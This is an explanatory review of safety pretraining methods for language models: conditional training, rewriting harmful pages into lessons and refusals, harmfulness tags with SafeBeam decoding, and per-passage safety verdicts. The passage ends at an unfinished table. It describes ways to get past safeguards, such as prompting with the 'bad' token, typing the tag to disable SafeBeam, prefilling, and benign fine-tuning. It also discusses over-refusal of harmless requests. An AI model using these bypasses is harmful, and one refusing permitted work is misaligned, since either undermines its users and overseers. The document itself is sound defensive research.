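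For both INST and MEDA, Perspective API scored passages of 2,000 tokens. Passages scoring 0.5 or more counted as toxic, and those below 0.1 as non-toxic. Passages in between got no label, and neither did a random share of the toxic and non-toxic ones, so about 65% of the passages in INST and 79% in MEDA stayed unchanged.

Prabhumoye and colleagues tested MEDA on passages, using either two fixed values or exact scores. In a 357-million-parameter model, the fixed values cut the probability of toxic text by 36%, compared with only 7% for exact scores. A score like 0.67 appears in front of relatively few passages, which may make its meaning harder to learn. Li and colleagues, who later used both methods for comparison, describe them as labelling each sentence rather than each passage, with MEDA giving the sentence's exact score.

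The comparison model was trained on filtered text, with non-toxic passages in place of the toxic ones. The table shows the results for the 8.3-billion-parameter models. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic. The AUC is an average over four tasks in which the model must recognise offensive or lewd text given a few examples.

| Model | Label in front of the prompt | Toxicity probability | AUC on recognition tasks |
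|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.35 | 0.547 |
| Filtered | None | 0.28 | 0.610 |
| INST | None | 0.30 | 0.617 |
| INST | "Non-toxic" | 0.11 | Not tested |

Without the label at generation, INST reduced toxicity less than filtering did. The large reduction came only when the researchers asked for non-toxic text. Training with labels let them steer the model away from toxic text, but only modestly changed what it wrote by default.

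INST was barely better than the filtered model at recognising toxicity, even though the filtered model had seen almost no passages that Perspective API rated as toxic. The smaller models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.57, close to chance, so differences between them mean little. These results offer no clear evidence that training on labelled toxic text makes a model better at recognising toxicity than replacing that text with clean text.

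INST does give some evidence about model size, however. With the label, INST cut toxicity probability by about 60% at 357 million parameters, 63% at 1.3 billion and 70% at 8.3 billion. Korbak and colleagues, when readers asked whether their own results would hold for models with billions of parameters, said they were not sure.

### The labeller as judge

Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to label the training data and to grade the models' output, which can make the method look better than it is. In the invented example, a perfect imitation of the good text is 0.53% toxic, and all of that toxic text is of a kind the labeller misses. If the same labeller grades the model's output, it will report no toxicity.

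The problem is most serious for toxicity, where a classifier stands in for human judgment, and less serious for Python style, where the checker's rules largely define the goal. Conditional training is less exposed to it than methods that search for whatever text scores highest, because the model imitates human-written text that the labeller rated as good. The model picks up the labeller's errors, but training does not specifically reward it for finding new ones.

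Prabhumoye and colleagues also used one tool, Perspective API, for both labelling and grading. They justify this by citing an earlier study in which its scores correlated at 0.97 with human ratings. That supports using the tool in general, but nobody in their own study checked INST's output by hand. A second classifier would have been a simple precaution. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used one when testing a filter on model outputs, so that Perspective API would not both filter and grade them.

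The best evidence against a purely circular effect comes from labels that no toxicity classifier produced. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers trained models with each document's web address as its label, then graded their output with Detoxify, following Korbak and colleagues' procedure. Detoxify's errors cannot have affected those labels. Starting a text with English Wikipedia's address reduced its toxicity, and did so more than in a model pretrained without addresses. This supports conditioning in general more than harm labels in particular, because asking for Wikipedia also changes the text's subject and style.

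### The "bad" mode

A model trained on text labelled good or bad can be prompted with the bad label to write bad text. Prabhumoye and colleagues concede that their toxic label would make a model generate toxic text. When readers asked, Korbak and colleagues said that their model also tends to write toxic text after the "bad" token, though not always, because about 95% of the training sentences carried that token and most of those were harmless. They had not systematically compared the model's abilities after the good and bad tokens.

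Their strict threshold has the side benefit of making the "bad" label less useful to an attacker. In the invented example with the first labeller, 450 of the 640 sentences marked bad are toxic, so an attacker who uses the "bad" label gets text that is about 70% toxic. If the labeller instead marks 95% of the corpus as bad, the bad text can be at most 5.3% toxic, hardly more than the corpus as a whole.

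The online discussion of the paper produced two further safeguards. A developer could delete the "bad" token from the model just before release, so an attacker would have to rediscover the numbers that represented it. Or the developer could block the corresponding direction in the model's activations. Neither has an obvious equivalent for INST, whose labels are ordinary words that any user can type.

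Deleting the token also doesn't remove what the model learned from the bad text, so Chen and colleagues' objection to conditional training still applies. This may be tolerable for toxicity, since insults are easy to find elsewhere, but it matters much more for weapons knowledge.

### Use in larger models

Korbak and colleagues write that PaLM 2, a large commercial model Google released in 2023, got good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data. The INST experiments make this plausible. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, labelling about 8% of all passages cut toxicity probability by 51% to 60%, compared with about 63% when 35% were labelled.

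It is unclear whether any later large model uses "good" and "bad" tokens. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu et al., 2026) reviews earlier work and names several research projects but no deployed model that does. This is weak evidence that none does, since most developers now describe their pretraining data only in general terms. Researchers have meanwhile developed other labels, including tags inserted at random in unsafe text and safety verdicts placed after each passage.

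Castillo and colleagues extend conditional training from two labels to 844 to avoid committing to one set of values before an expensive training run. They label each short segment of text with groups of features from a sparse autoencoder, and train a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, to use these labels.

Mancelle-3B also keeps its labels out of the text, in a separate channel that the model reads as it writes each segment and that the text cannot alter. Without a label, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is in. Its next-token prediction is in effect an average over the possible kinds, weighted by how likely the context makes each one, so whoever writes the context can change the prediction. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity models share this weakness, because only the first sentence has a label at generation and everything after it depends partly on context.

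In one test, an attacker added text to the prompt to make the model drop a concept that its labels called for. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant of similar size that received the concept as a written instruction, kept 26%. However, attacks on the model's internal activations weakened the labels about as much as they weakened other forms of steering. The experiment shows that labels can withstand hostile text, but it did not measure harmful output because the concepts came from a general benchmark.

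Better labels also take more compute. Korbak and colleagues consider the compute needed for labelling small, because the labeller can be much smaller than the model and developers can reuse the labels in later training runs. Castillo and colleagues kept labelling to between 5% and 10% of their compute by labelling 54 billion tokens and repeating them almost ten times. They estimate that labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would have taken about half as much compute as pretraining. Their labeller runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, which is larger than the model they were training, so labelling would take a smaller share of the compute for a larger model with the same labeller.

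## Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

Filtering removes a harmful page's facts along with its wording, and conditional training keeps both. Maini and colleagues tried to keep the facts and change the wording. For SafeLM, their 1.7-billion-parameter model, they used other language models to rewrite moderately unsafe web pages as lessons and turn the worst pages into examples of refusal. They compare this to how children learn about war or racism from an adult who explains what was wrong with it. They argue that a model trained without any text about harm cannot respond properly when a user brings it up.

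### Scoring the pages

*SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model with the same size and design as SafeLM. Maini and colleagues took SafeLM's training text from the same kinds of sources: web pages selected for educational value, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Educational pages tend to contain less abuse than the web as a whole, so SafeLM started from a fairly clean corpus.

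Each page gets a score from 0 to 5 for the worst thing in it. Mild swearing scores 1. Personal insults and casual financial advice score 2. Stereotypes about a group and non-graphic sexual content score 3. Slurs, extremist beliefs and encouragement of self-harm score 4. Threats, hate speech and instructions for illegal acts score 5. The scale measures how suitable a page is for a general audience, so it mixes offensiveness with danger.

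Two labellers score every page. One is Qwen 2.5-7B, a general language model that reads the page together with the scoring rules. The other is a much smaller classifier, fine-tuned on pages that a stronger model had already scored. The program keeps the higher of the two scores, which catches more unsafe pages at the price of more false alarms. Suppose, as an invented example, that each labeller misses 20% of unsafe pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and that their mistakes are independent. Then together they

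$$\text{miss } 0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\% \qquad \text{and wrongly flag } 1 - 0.95^2 \approx 9.8\%$$

Real labellers often stumble over the same pages, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

A filter that wrongly flags a harmless page deletes it. Here, a mistaken harm score of 1, 2 or 3 only causes the page to be rewritten, but a mistaken 4 or 5 turns it into a refusal of something harmless. Some of the labellers that Maini and colleagues tried and rejected made such mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity.

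### Lessons, refusals and moral articles

Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. For each page, a program picked a format at random, such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script or a conversation between a parent and a child. The instructions required Llama to keep all the ideas in the original, write for middle-school pupils, put an explanation next to anything sensitive, and make every sentence safe when read alone. This last requirement is sensible because a model trained on the text could otherwise learn a harmful sentence and later reproduce it without a warning that appeared earlier in the text.

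Early versions of the instructions asked for a high-level summary, which produced text so sanitised that it often skipped important details. Asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud worked much better. The resulting dataset, SafeWeb, has over 100 billion tokens. Phrases associated with crime and violence are much rarer in it than in the original pages, but some remain because lessons on subjects such as massacres have to mention the violence.

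The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which a user asks for something based on the harmful page. An assistant politely declines, explains the problem and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The researchers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher to make the dialogues more varied.

For the third dataset, Moral Education, a language model rewrote these dialogues as articles like those on an educational website. The articles are in the third person and focus on the ethical principle instead of the particular request. The aim was to make the lesson apply outside conversations too.

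Maini and colleagues give one example of a rewritten page. The original shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims are still hanging, the third is on the ground, and such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is website clutter, such as image counts and an invitation to comment. In the rewritten version, a child tells a parent about an old postcard of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that these were lynchings, which were often motivated by racism, and that everyone deserves to be treated with kindness.

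The rewrite adds a moral judgment that the original page lacked. But its opening omits the town, the year and the souvenir trade, and it includes trees that are not in the caption. Rewriting can remove facts and introduce made-up details, and a model trained on the rewritten text learns those details too.

A more harmful page would be handled the other way. For example, a hypothetical forum post on how to open credit cards in a stranger's name might become, in RefuseWeb, a dialogue in which a student asks a teacher how to do this and the teacher declines and explains what it does to the victim. In Moral Education, that dialogue would become an article on why identity theft is wrong, and neither version would include the method.

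SafeLM's recipe removes instructions from the worst pages and is meant to preserve knowledge everywhere else. This makes it a poor substitute for the weapons filters in *Deep Ignorance*, which target technical facts regardless of tone. SafeLM's data is mainly meant to change the model's disposition.

The recipe also takes a lot of compute for a small model. By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6. If Qwen read all 600 billion tokens of a training run, scoring took more compute than training SafeLM itself:

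$$\frac{2 \times 7 \text{ billion} \times 600 \text{ billion}}{6 \times 1.7 \text{ billion} \times 600 \text{ billion}} \approx 1.4$$

Generating SafeWeb's 100 billion tokens would add about another quarter of the training compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same scoring would take only about 3% of the training compute.

### What each dataset adds

To measure the effect of the data, Maini and colleagues pretrained models on five mixtures. They gave each model the same instruction tuning, including refusal training, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the mathematics fine-tuning.

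| Pretraining text | ASR after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All original pages | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| Moral articles added | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

Training only on the safest pages made the model less safe than training on everything. Adding the rewritten pages more than made up for this, which fits the researchers' view that a model needs exposure to harmful subjects in some form. By their own figures, moral education brought the smallest gain, although they write that it brought the largest. It cut the attack success rate by the fewest points and by the smallest proportion, 20%, compared with 23% for rewriting and 25% for refusals. The rate was lowest after the moral articles were added because they came last.

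Adding the moral articles last may have made them look less effective, since the earlier additions had already removed the easier failures. The study tested four of the eight possible ways to combine the three datasets with the safest pages, counting the option of adding none. No model had refusals without rewriting, or moral articles without refusals. The results therefore don't rule out that refusals alone would have brought the ASR down to 25%, which would make the expensive rewriting unnecessary for safety.

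Adding the new datasets to the original pages would have been an even more useful test. Every model with new data also lost the unsafe originals, so we can't tell from the experiment whether removing them helped. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% suggests that removal alone does harm. A model trained on the raw web plus refusals and moral articles might have done as well or better.

RefuseWeb consists of harmful requests and polite refusals, and a model passes the test by politely refusing harmful requests. Some of the improvement could also come from practice at this kind of exchange, without the model better understanding why a request is harmful. The rewritten pages look nothing like the test, so their 10-point effect is better evidence that the content of pretraining text matters.

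Maini and colleagues report a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% for the whole recipe in the abstract of their published NeurIPS 2025 paper. The preprint's abstract has the same figures, but its introduction gives 8.3%. The new text accounts for 18.8 of the 30.4 points, or about 62%. The rest came after the researchers added the harmfulness tag, a control token scattered through unsafe text.

### General ability

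Maini and colleagues report no loss of general ability. Across nine benchmarks, the average score was 42.8% with all the original pages, 42.7% with only the safest, 43.5% with rewriting added, and 42.9% with all three new datasets.

Although the average stayed steady, scores on some tests fell slightly. The model trained with all three datasets scored 33.3% on TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, compared with 35.2% for the model trained on the original pages. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 4.7% compared with 7.0%. Two other tests could hardly have detected a loss, because all the models scored close to what guessing would give. They scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions where guessing gives 25%, and about 20% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%.

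SafeLM did much worse in a later comparison. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, which they call its standard-pretrained counterpart, after the same kind of safety post-training. SafeLM averaged 27.4% on four benchmarks, and SmolLM2 averaged 48.0%. They interpret the gap as a sign that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

But SmolLM2 had far more training. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the cards for the base model, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, and the assistant version that Shang and colleagues tested, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, both list a budget of 600 billion tokens. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on about 11 trillion tokens, or 18 times as many, and published its scores at several points during training.

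| Model | Pretraining tokens | MMLU | GSM8K | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, instruction-tuned | 0.6 trillion | 26.6% | 5.3% | 56.7% |
| SmolLM2, partly trained | 6 trillion | 29.6% | 4.3% | 58.9% |
| SmolLM2, finished base model | 11 trillion | 48.9% | 32.6% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-trained | 11 trillion | 49.6% | 31.8% | 64.9% |

After training on 6 trillion tokens, ten times as many as SafeLM, SmolLM2 still scored close to chance on MMLU and slightly below SafeLM on GSM8K, a mathematics test. Most of its advantage on these two tests appeared later. Its GSM8K score rose from 10.0% to 32.6% in the last trillion tokens alone. By then, 14% of the training text was mathematics, including a small amount of material based on GSM8K's own training problems. The comparison at 6 trillion tokens slightly favors SafeLM because SmolLM2 had not yet gone through the final phase of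 training, when parameter updates shrink to zero and scores usually improve.

The raw-text model that Maini and colleagues trained is a better control because they pretrained it and SafeLM with the same setup. On the four benchmarks in the later comparison, it averages 27.7%, almost the same as SafeLM's 27.4%. The two studies may have run the tests somewhat differently, but with a difference of only 0.3 points, the safety data can explain little of SafeLM's poor performance. SafeLM is weak mainly because its training run was short.

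Sam and colleagues also compared 1.7-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on 600 billion tokens. They started with only safe pages and added the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles at different points in training.

| When the new safety data begins | Average of seven benchmarks | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
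| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The model in the last row trained only on safe pages, so the table can show that the new data does not reduce performance relative to filtering, but not relative to training on raw web text. The raw-text model of Maini and colleagues is the only control for that second comparison.

The model with new data from the start gained 8.0 points over the model without it, summed across the seven tests, and 6.7 of those points came from TriviaQA. Rewritten pages seem to supply facts that a filter throws away. Yet in the earlier study, adding rewritten pages to the safest pages lowered the TriviaQA score slightly, from 34.6% to 33.0%. Similar models also scored several times higher on TriviaQA in that study, so the two studies probably ran the test differently, and it is hard to know which result to trust.

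There is fairly good evidence that this kind of data does not noticeably weaken a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, but little evidence about stronger models. Lessons written for middle-school pupils might reduce a stronger model's depth in history, medicine or law, and these small models contain too little knowledge for the loss to show.

### Over-refusal

A model trained on many refusals might start to refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this on PHTest, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful or touch on controversial subjects. They sampled 300 requests for each model and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies into helpful answers, unhelpful attempts, partial refusals and full refusals. A reply counts as a partial refusal if, for example, it calls killing time at an airport unsafe but then suggests ways to do it.

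In the preprint's test of 300 requests, the safety-pretrained model was at least as helpful as the ordinary one. The introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness through over-refusal, but the results section reports none. With a sample of that size, a difference of a few percentage points could easily be chance, so the test rules out a large increase in refusals but not a small one.

Sam and colleagues used requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions for assistants. When they generated text in the usual way, models that received the safety data from the start, or after 20% of training, complied slightly more often than those that received it later or never. Alpaca is an easier test than PHTest because few of its requests sound dangerous. A model could answer nearly all of them and still refuse harmless requests that do sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

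When the researchers also used the harmfulness tag to steer generation, models with earlier safety data refused somewhat more often, though more of their remaining answers were helpful. Over-refusal seems to depend at least partly on how a developer generates text from the model, not only on the refusals in its pretraining data.

### Rewriting during training

SafeLM's developers rewrote whole documents before training began, so the model mostly saw harmful subjects in a safe form. Users, however, may give a model unsafe text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Meta called Self-Improving Pretraining, which keeps the unsafe beginning of a text and changes only what comes next.

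They cut each document into chunks of 128 tokens. If $x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}$ are the chunks so far, a model that has already been through post-training writes a safer or better version $\hat{x}_j$ of the next chunk. The new model then learns to continue the original text with the improved chunk, by pushing up

$$\log \pi(\hat{x}_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1})$$

In SafeLM's data, the earlier chunks would be rewritten too. Keeping the originals trains the model to steer away from harm after a text has turned harmful.

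Tan and colleagues used a version of Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter and trained it further because it had refused to rewrite unsafe text. They rewarded it for copying safe chunks exactly and for making unsafe ones safe and coherent. By the end of training, its copies of safe chunks overlapped with the originals by 98%. Copying safe text avoids some of the damage that wrongly flagging it can do in SafeLM's pipeline, which changes the form of every flagged page.

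A second model can also act as a judge. It compares candidates for the next chunk of text, which may include the original, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts, and training favours the best one. The new model's attempts are poor and rarely chosen early in training, but they are chosen more often later, so the model learns increasingly from its own better writing.

Tan and colleagues tested this on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on web text selected for unsafe content. The safety score is an average over five test sets. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's continuation of an ordinary text to one written by a fully pretrained Llama 2 model of the same size.

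| Training target | Safety score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original chunk | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten chunk | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Better of original and rewrite | 96.4 | 5.3% |
| Better of own attempt and rewrite | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting alone accounts for nearly all the improvement in safety, and the judge mainly improves the quality of the writing. But a model can also score well on safety because its text is incoherent, since incoherent text is rarely harmful. The finished Llama model scores only 76.9, well below even the model trained on the original unsafe chunks. The model trained on unsafe chunks had so little training that its text almost never won a comparison. In another run, a model trained on its own unjudged attempts ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which contained nothing harmful.

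The results from continuing to train the finished Llama model are more convincing because it could already write. Its safety score rose from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary further training on the same text lowered it to 75.5. Its average on general benchmarks also rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.1. In this experiment, the judge chose among the original chunk and 16 of the model's own attempts, with no rewrites. Once a model writes well enough, picking its safest attempts may work without a rewriter, though generating and judging 16 attempts for every chunk takes a lot of compute.

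In Self-Improving Pretraining, a larger model did the final grading, but it used the same safety question as the judge did in training, so the scores may partly reflect gaps in that question. The safety tests also covered only the pretrained model. SafeLM's 20% was measured after instruction tuning and further training on school mathematics, and nobody has yet tested a Self-Improving Pretraining model this way.

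## Tagging unsafe text and inserting safety verdicts

A conditionally trained model learns to predict whether the next sentence will be good or bad, but its developers block the "bad" token during generation, so the prediction goes unused. Two later designs use such a prediction to detect unsafe text during generation. SafeLM inserts a tag throughout unsafe training text, and a decoding method then steers the model away from continuations where the tag is likely. Safety Reflection Pretraining puts a short verdict after every passage, safe or unsafe, and the model stops once it has written "Unsafe".

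### The harmfulness tag

The tag is a single new token that stands for potentially unsafe content. Maini and colleagues insert it before each word of an unsafe text with a probability of 5%, so a 200-word unsafe page gets about ten tags. Safe text gets none. As Sam and colleagues point out, the model learns to predict the tag like ordinary text, so the training objective stays the same.

The program selects unsafe text by its original safety score, so the corpus presumably keeps some harmful pages in their original wording alongside the rewritten ones. The researchers also added a small share of tagged answers to the instruction-tuning data so that the model would keep associating the tag with harm.

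The recipe determines what a perfect predictor would learn. What follows is a calculation from the recipe, not a result that the researchers report. The model can't see the safety score and has to infer it from the text so far. Safe text contributes nothing to the tag's probability, so

$$P(\text{tag next} \mid \text{text so far}) = 0.05 \times P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{text so far})$$

The tag's probability should never rise much above 0.05, even for the most obviously harmful text, so a probability of 0.02 corresponds to a 40% chance that the text is unsafe.

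The model predicts tags from the preceding text, including any earlier tags. The first tag comes after about 20 positions on average. After that, the text is certainly unsafe, and the chance of another tag at each position is 5% whatever the words are. The model can then predict tags without using the content, so the later tags in a long page probably teach it little about recognising harm.

The absence of tags is also informative. The chance that 100 positions of unsafe text all go untagged is

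$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006$$

Let $q$ be the probability that a text is unsafe, judging by its words alone. After $n$ positions without a tag, Bayes' rule lowers it to

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{words, no tags}) = \frac{q \times 0.95^{n}}{q \times 0.95^{n} + (1 - q)}$$

Suppose a text is 99% likely to be unsafe based on its words. After 100 positions without a tag, that probability falls to about 37%, and the chance that a tag comes next falls from almost 5% to 1.8%. If the text is instead 50% likely to be unsafe based on its words, the chance of a tag falls to 0.03% after the same 100 positions.

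This could be a problem during generation, because a harmful answer that contains no tags looks more like safe text as it gets longer. An alarm that went off at a fixed tag probability would therefore become less sensitive. A real model only approximates these probabilities, so the effect may be weaker.

### Steering with SafeBeam

SafeBeam modifies beam search, a decoding method that keeps several unfinished texts at once. At each step, beam search extends every text with its most likely next tokens and keeps the extended texts with the highest total probability. Before this selection, SafeBeam computes the probability that the tag would come next in each extended text and discards the half with the highest probabilities. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining texts.

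For an invented example, suppose that SafeBeam keeps only one text at a time, and that the text so far is "I was so angry with my neighbour that I". It considers four next words:

| Next word | Probability of the word | Probability of a tag after it | Implied chance that the text is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | 0.30 | 0.021 | 42% |
| threatened | 0.20 | 0.028 | 56% |
| left | 0.15 | 0.003 | 6% |
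| cried | 0.10 | 0.002 | 4% |

Ordinary beam search would choose "hit". SafeBeam discards "threatened" and "hit", which have the highest tag probabilities, and chooses "left" because it is more likely than "cried". The tag does not have to appear in the text.

The problem with untagged text largely doesn't affect SafeBeam, because SafeBeam only compares candidates with each other. All candidates at a given step have the same number of untagged positions, so the missing tags lower the odds of "unsafe" by the same factor for each and don't change their order.

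SafeBeam always keeps half of the candidates, even if all four continue a set of bomb-making instructions. It also discards two when all four are harmless, possibly including the best one. A user could disable the comparison by typing the tag into the prompt, since every candidate would then have a tag probability of about 5%. To prevent this, the provider would have to strip the tag from users' input.

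SafeBeam also takes more computation than ordinary beam search, which runs the model once per step for each text it keeps, because SafeBeam has to run it for every candidate token for each text. Sam and colleagues kept 10 texts in their tests. With, say, 10 candidate tokens for each, SafeBeam would need 100 runs per step instead of 10.

### How much the tag adds

Maini and colleagues tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, always alongside the rewritten pages, refusals and moral articles. Tagging 5% gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR), but they don't report the ASR for each setting, so it is hard to tell whether the choice matters much. They describe 5% as a balance between a signal that is too sparse and one that is too strong.

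The same calculation suggests one reason why more tags might not help. The first tag arrives after about 10 positions on average at a 10% rate, compared with about 33 at 3%, so the model has less text where it must recognise harm from the words. At 3%, though, each position carries less information about whether the text is unsafe.

The ASR after benign fine-tuning was about 20% with the three new datasets and fell to about 8% when tags and SafeBeam were added. Three things changed between these results: the pretraining text had tags, the instruction-tuning data had tagged answers, and the model generated its answers with SafeBeam.

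The charts in the paper suggest that SafeBeam produced most of the improvement. They show 23.0% for the model trained on the three datasets, although the text gives 20.0%. They also show 23.0% for safety pretraining without SafeBeam. If this second 23.0% comes from a tagged model, tagging made no difference until SafeBeam used the tags. But the researchers may have shown the result of one untagged model twice.

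For base models, the charts show an ASR of 28.8% without SafeBeam and 11.6% with it. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the tag's effect. According to Sam and colleagues, who followed the same procedure, the standard method drew each token at random from the ten most likely, so SafeBeam both added the tag check and replaced random sampling with a search for probable text. Small models often repeat themselves under beam search, and repetitive answers are less likely to count as harmful. Testing ordinary beam search on the same model would show how much of the drop came from the tag.

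### A verdict after every passage

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Li and colleagues who argue for leaving toxic text in, introduced Safety Reflection Pretraining in *Beyond Safe Data*. Their program splits each document into sentences and joins neighbouring sentences into passages of up to about 100 words. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters, then judges each passage. The program inserts the verdict directly after the passage, between two markers that separate it from the ordinary text.

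A safe passage gets the verdict "Safe", while an unsafe one gets "Unsafe" and a category, such as violence, followed by the token that normally ends a text. The program then puts the passages back in their original order, so the document continues after an unsafe passage. The model still learns from the whole document, and it also learns that the end token follows an "Unsafe" verdict.

The classifier sometimes gives a third, intermediate verdict, "controversial". One printed example is an old account of a debate about war against Native Americans. The classifier labels the opening sentence safe and the next passage controversial. That passage describes Native Americans as simple and childlike. The wording stays the same, whereas a filter might have deleted the document and SafeLM's pipeline might have rewritten it.

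Instruction tuning uses the same format. Each reply starts with a verdict on the user's request, and another verdict follows each passage. This gives the model a chance to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. In one test, Li and colleagues forced the model to begin a reply about breaking into a car as a list of instructions. The model added a sentence of near-nonsense, wrote an "Unsafe" verdict and stopped.

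Labelling takes far less compute than in SafeLM's recipe because the classifier is so small. By the same rule of thumb as before, running it over all the training text takes about 12% as much compute as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \text{ billion}}{6 \times 1.7 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.12$$

On a set of safety benchmarks, the classifier recognised 91.3% of unsafe answers and passed 96.4% of safe ones. The researchers also tested the SafeLM classifier, which scored 70.2% and 87.5%. Many "Unsafe" verdicts in the training text could still be wrong, because most web text is harmless. If 100 of 10,000 passages were unsafe and the error rates matched those on the benchmarks, the classifier would flag 91 unsafe passages and about 356 safe ones, so only about one "Unsafe" verdict in five would be correct. Ordinary web pages are probably easier to judge than benchmark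 answers, but each false alarm trains the model to stop after harmless text.

The finished model shows little sign of this. Li and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with and without verdicts. The model with verdicts averaged 46.8% on six general benchmarks, compared with 47.6% for the model without them. It gave helpful answers to 96.0% of everyday requests, compared with 93.7%, a difference of about seven of the 300 requests in the test, which could be chance.

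The length of the passages matters too. The researchers trained 360-million-parameter models with a verdict after at most 100, 200, 300 or 1,000 words, and attacked them by forcing each reply to begin with the first few characters of a harmful answer. The models complied with the harmful request in 21.2% of replies with the 100-word limit, 27.0% with 200, 39.4% with 300 and 33.0% with 1,000. The 100-word limit also gave the best results against an attack that adds an optimised string of words to the request. The researchers didn't try passages shorter than 100 words, so the best length could be shorter still.

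In another version of the method, a 20-billion-parameter model adds to each verdict a hint of roughly 15 words about what the next passage should contain. The hint is meant to connect the passages, so that the verdicts become part of the trained model's ordinary writing instead of interrupting it. Labelling takes much more compute in this version, because the model that writes the hints is more than ten times as large as the one being trained.

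### Random tags and regular verdicts

Li and colleagues criticise SafeLM's tags because their positions are random. A tag can come before the harmful words it is supposed to mark, so it isn't a judgment of the text the model has just read. They argue that this is why SafeLM works much less well without SafeBeam. A model with verdicts can use ordinary decoding, since it writes its judgment at regular points and then ends the text itself.

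The criticism is right about how the two models behave under ordinary decoding. In SafeLM's training text, harmful content simply continues after a tag, so training doesn't teach the model to stop after writing one. But an early tag can be useful. Its probability estimates whether the whole text is unsafe, including the part not yet written, so it can rise before the model has written anything harmful. A verdict covers only the passage before it, so the user may already have received up to 100 words of a harmful answer when the model writes "Unsafe", unless the provider withholds each passage until the model has written its verdict.

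Tags could also work without SafeBeam if the provider ended the reply as soon as the model wrote a tag. A perfect predictor would tag 99.4% of unsafe texts within 100 positions, typically after about 20. Sam and colleagues use a similar rule within SafeBeam, where a generated tag ends the reply and the provider can substitute a stock refusal. Maini and colleagues report no ASR for this rule alone, so it is unclear how well a real model would perform.

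Verdicts give the model a clearer signal about safe text than tags do. A missing tag at one position is very weak evidence that the text is safe, because 95% of positions in unsafe text have no tag either. A "Safe" verdict applies to a whole passage. Since every passage gets a verdict, the model has to make this judgment regularly, even in harmless documents.

Verdicts gave no protection against attacks unless post-training used them too. SafeLM's tag may have a similar problem. The file name of the assistant model that locuslab released lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not tags. If that model never learned the tag, SafeBeam cannot work on it as intended, and anyone testing the two together would underestimate the method.

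### A medical world with invented drugs

Li and colleagues also object to the idea that safe training text makes a safe model. A model might combine harmless facts into a harmful answer that appears nowhere in its training data. This is hard to test on web text because nobody knows everything a web corpus contains. They built an artificial world, MedSafetyWorld, in which they control every fact.

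The basic version has 10,000 drugs with invented names and 1,500 outcomes, such as lower blood pressure or heart failure, some of which are unsafe. A drug, or a pair of drugs, leads to an outcome, and a program turns each of these links into sentences that start with either the drug or the outcome. The researchers count "Drug B leads to heart failure" as harmless because it warns about a side effect. They count "Heart failure can be caused by drug B" as harmful because it answers the question of how to give someone heart failure. When the outcome is safe, they treat both directions as harmless.

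The study compared 135-million-parameter models pretrained on five versions of the text, with about 2.5 billion tokens per model. The ordinary version kept everything. The filtered version left out the harmful sentences but kept the side-effect warnings, and a stricter filter removed the warnings too. The rewritten version changed each harmful sentence to describe the outcome as dangerous. The last version added safety verdicts to the filtered text. After post-training, all the models refused direct requests for harm.

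The researchers then attacked the models in two ways. In the prefilling attack, they forced the reply to start with either "The" or a forged "Safe" verdict, and they counted whichever opening worked better. The second attack was to fine-tune the model on harmless questions from the same world. An attack succeeded if the model named a drug that causes the unsafe outcome. With 10,000 drugs to choose from, a model would hardly ever do this by guessing.

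| Pretraining text | ASR with prefilling | ASR after benign fine-tuning |
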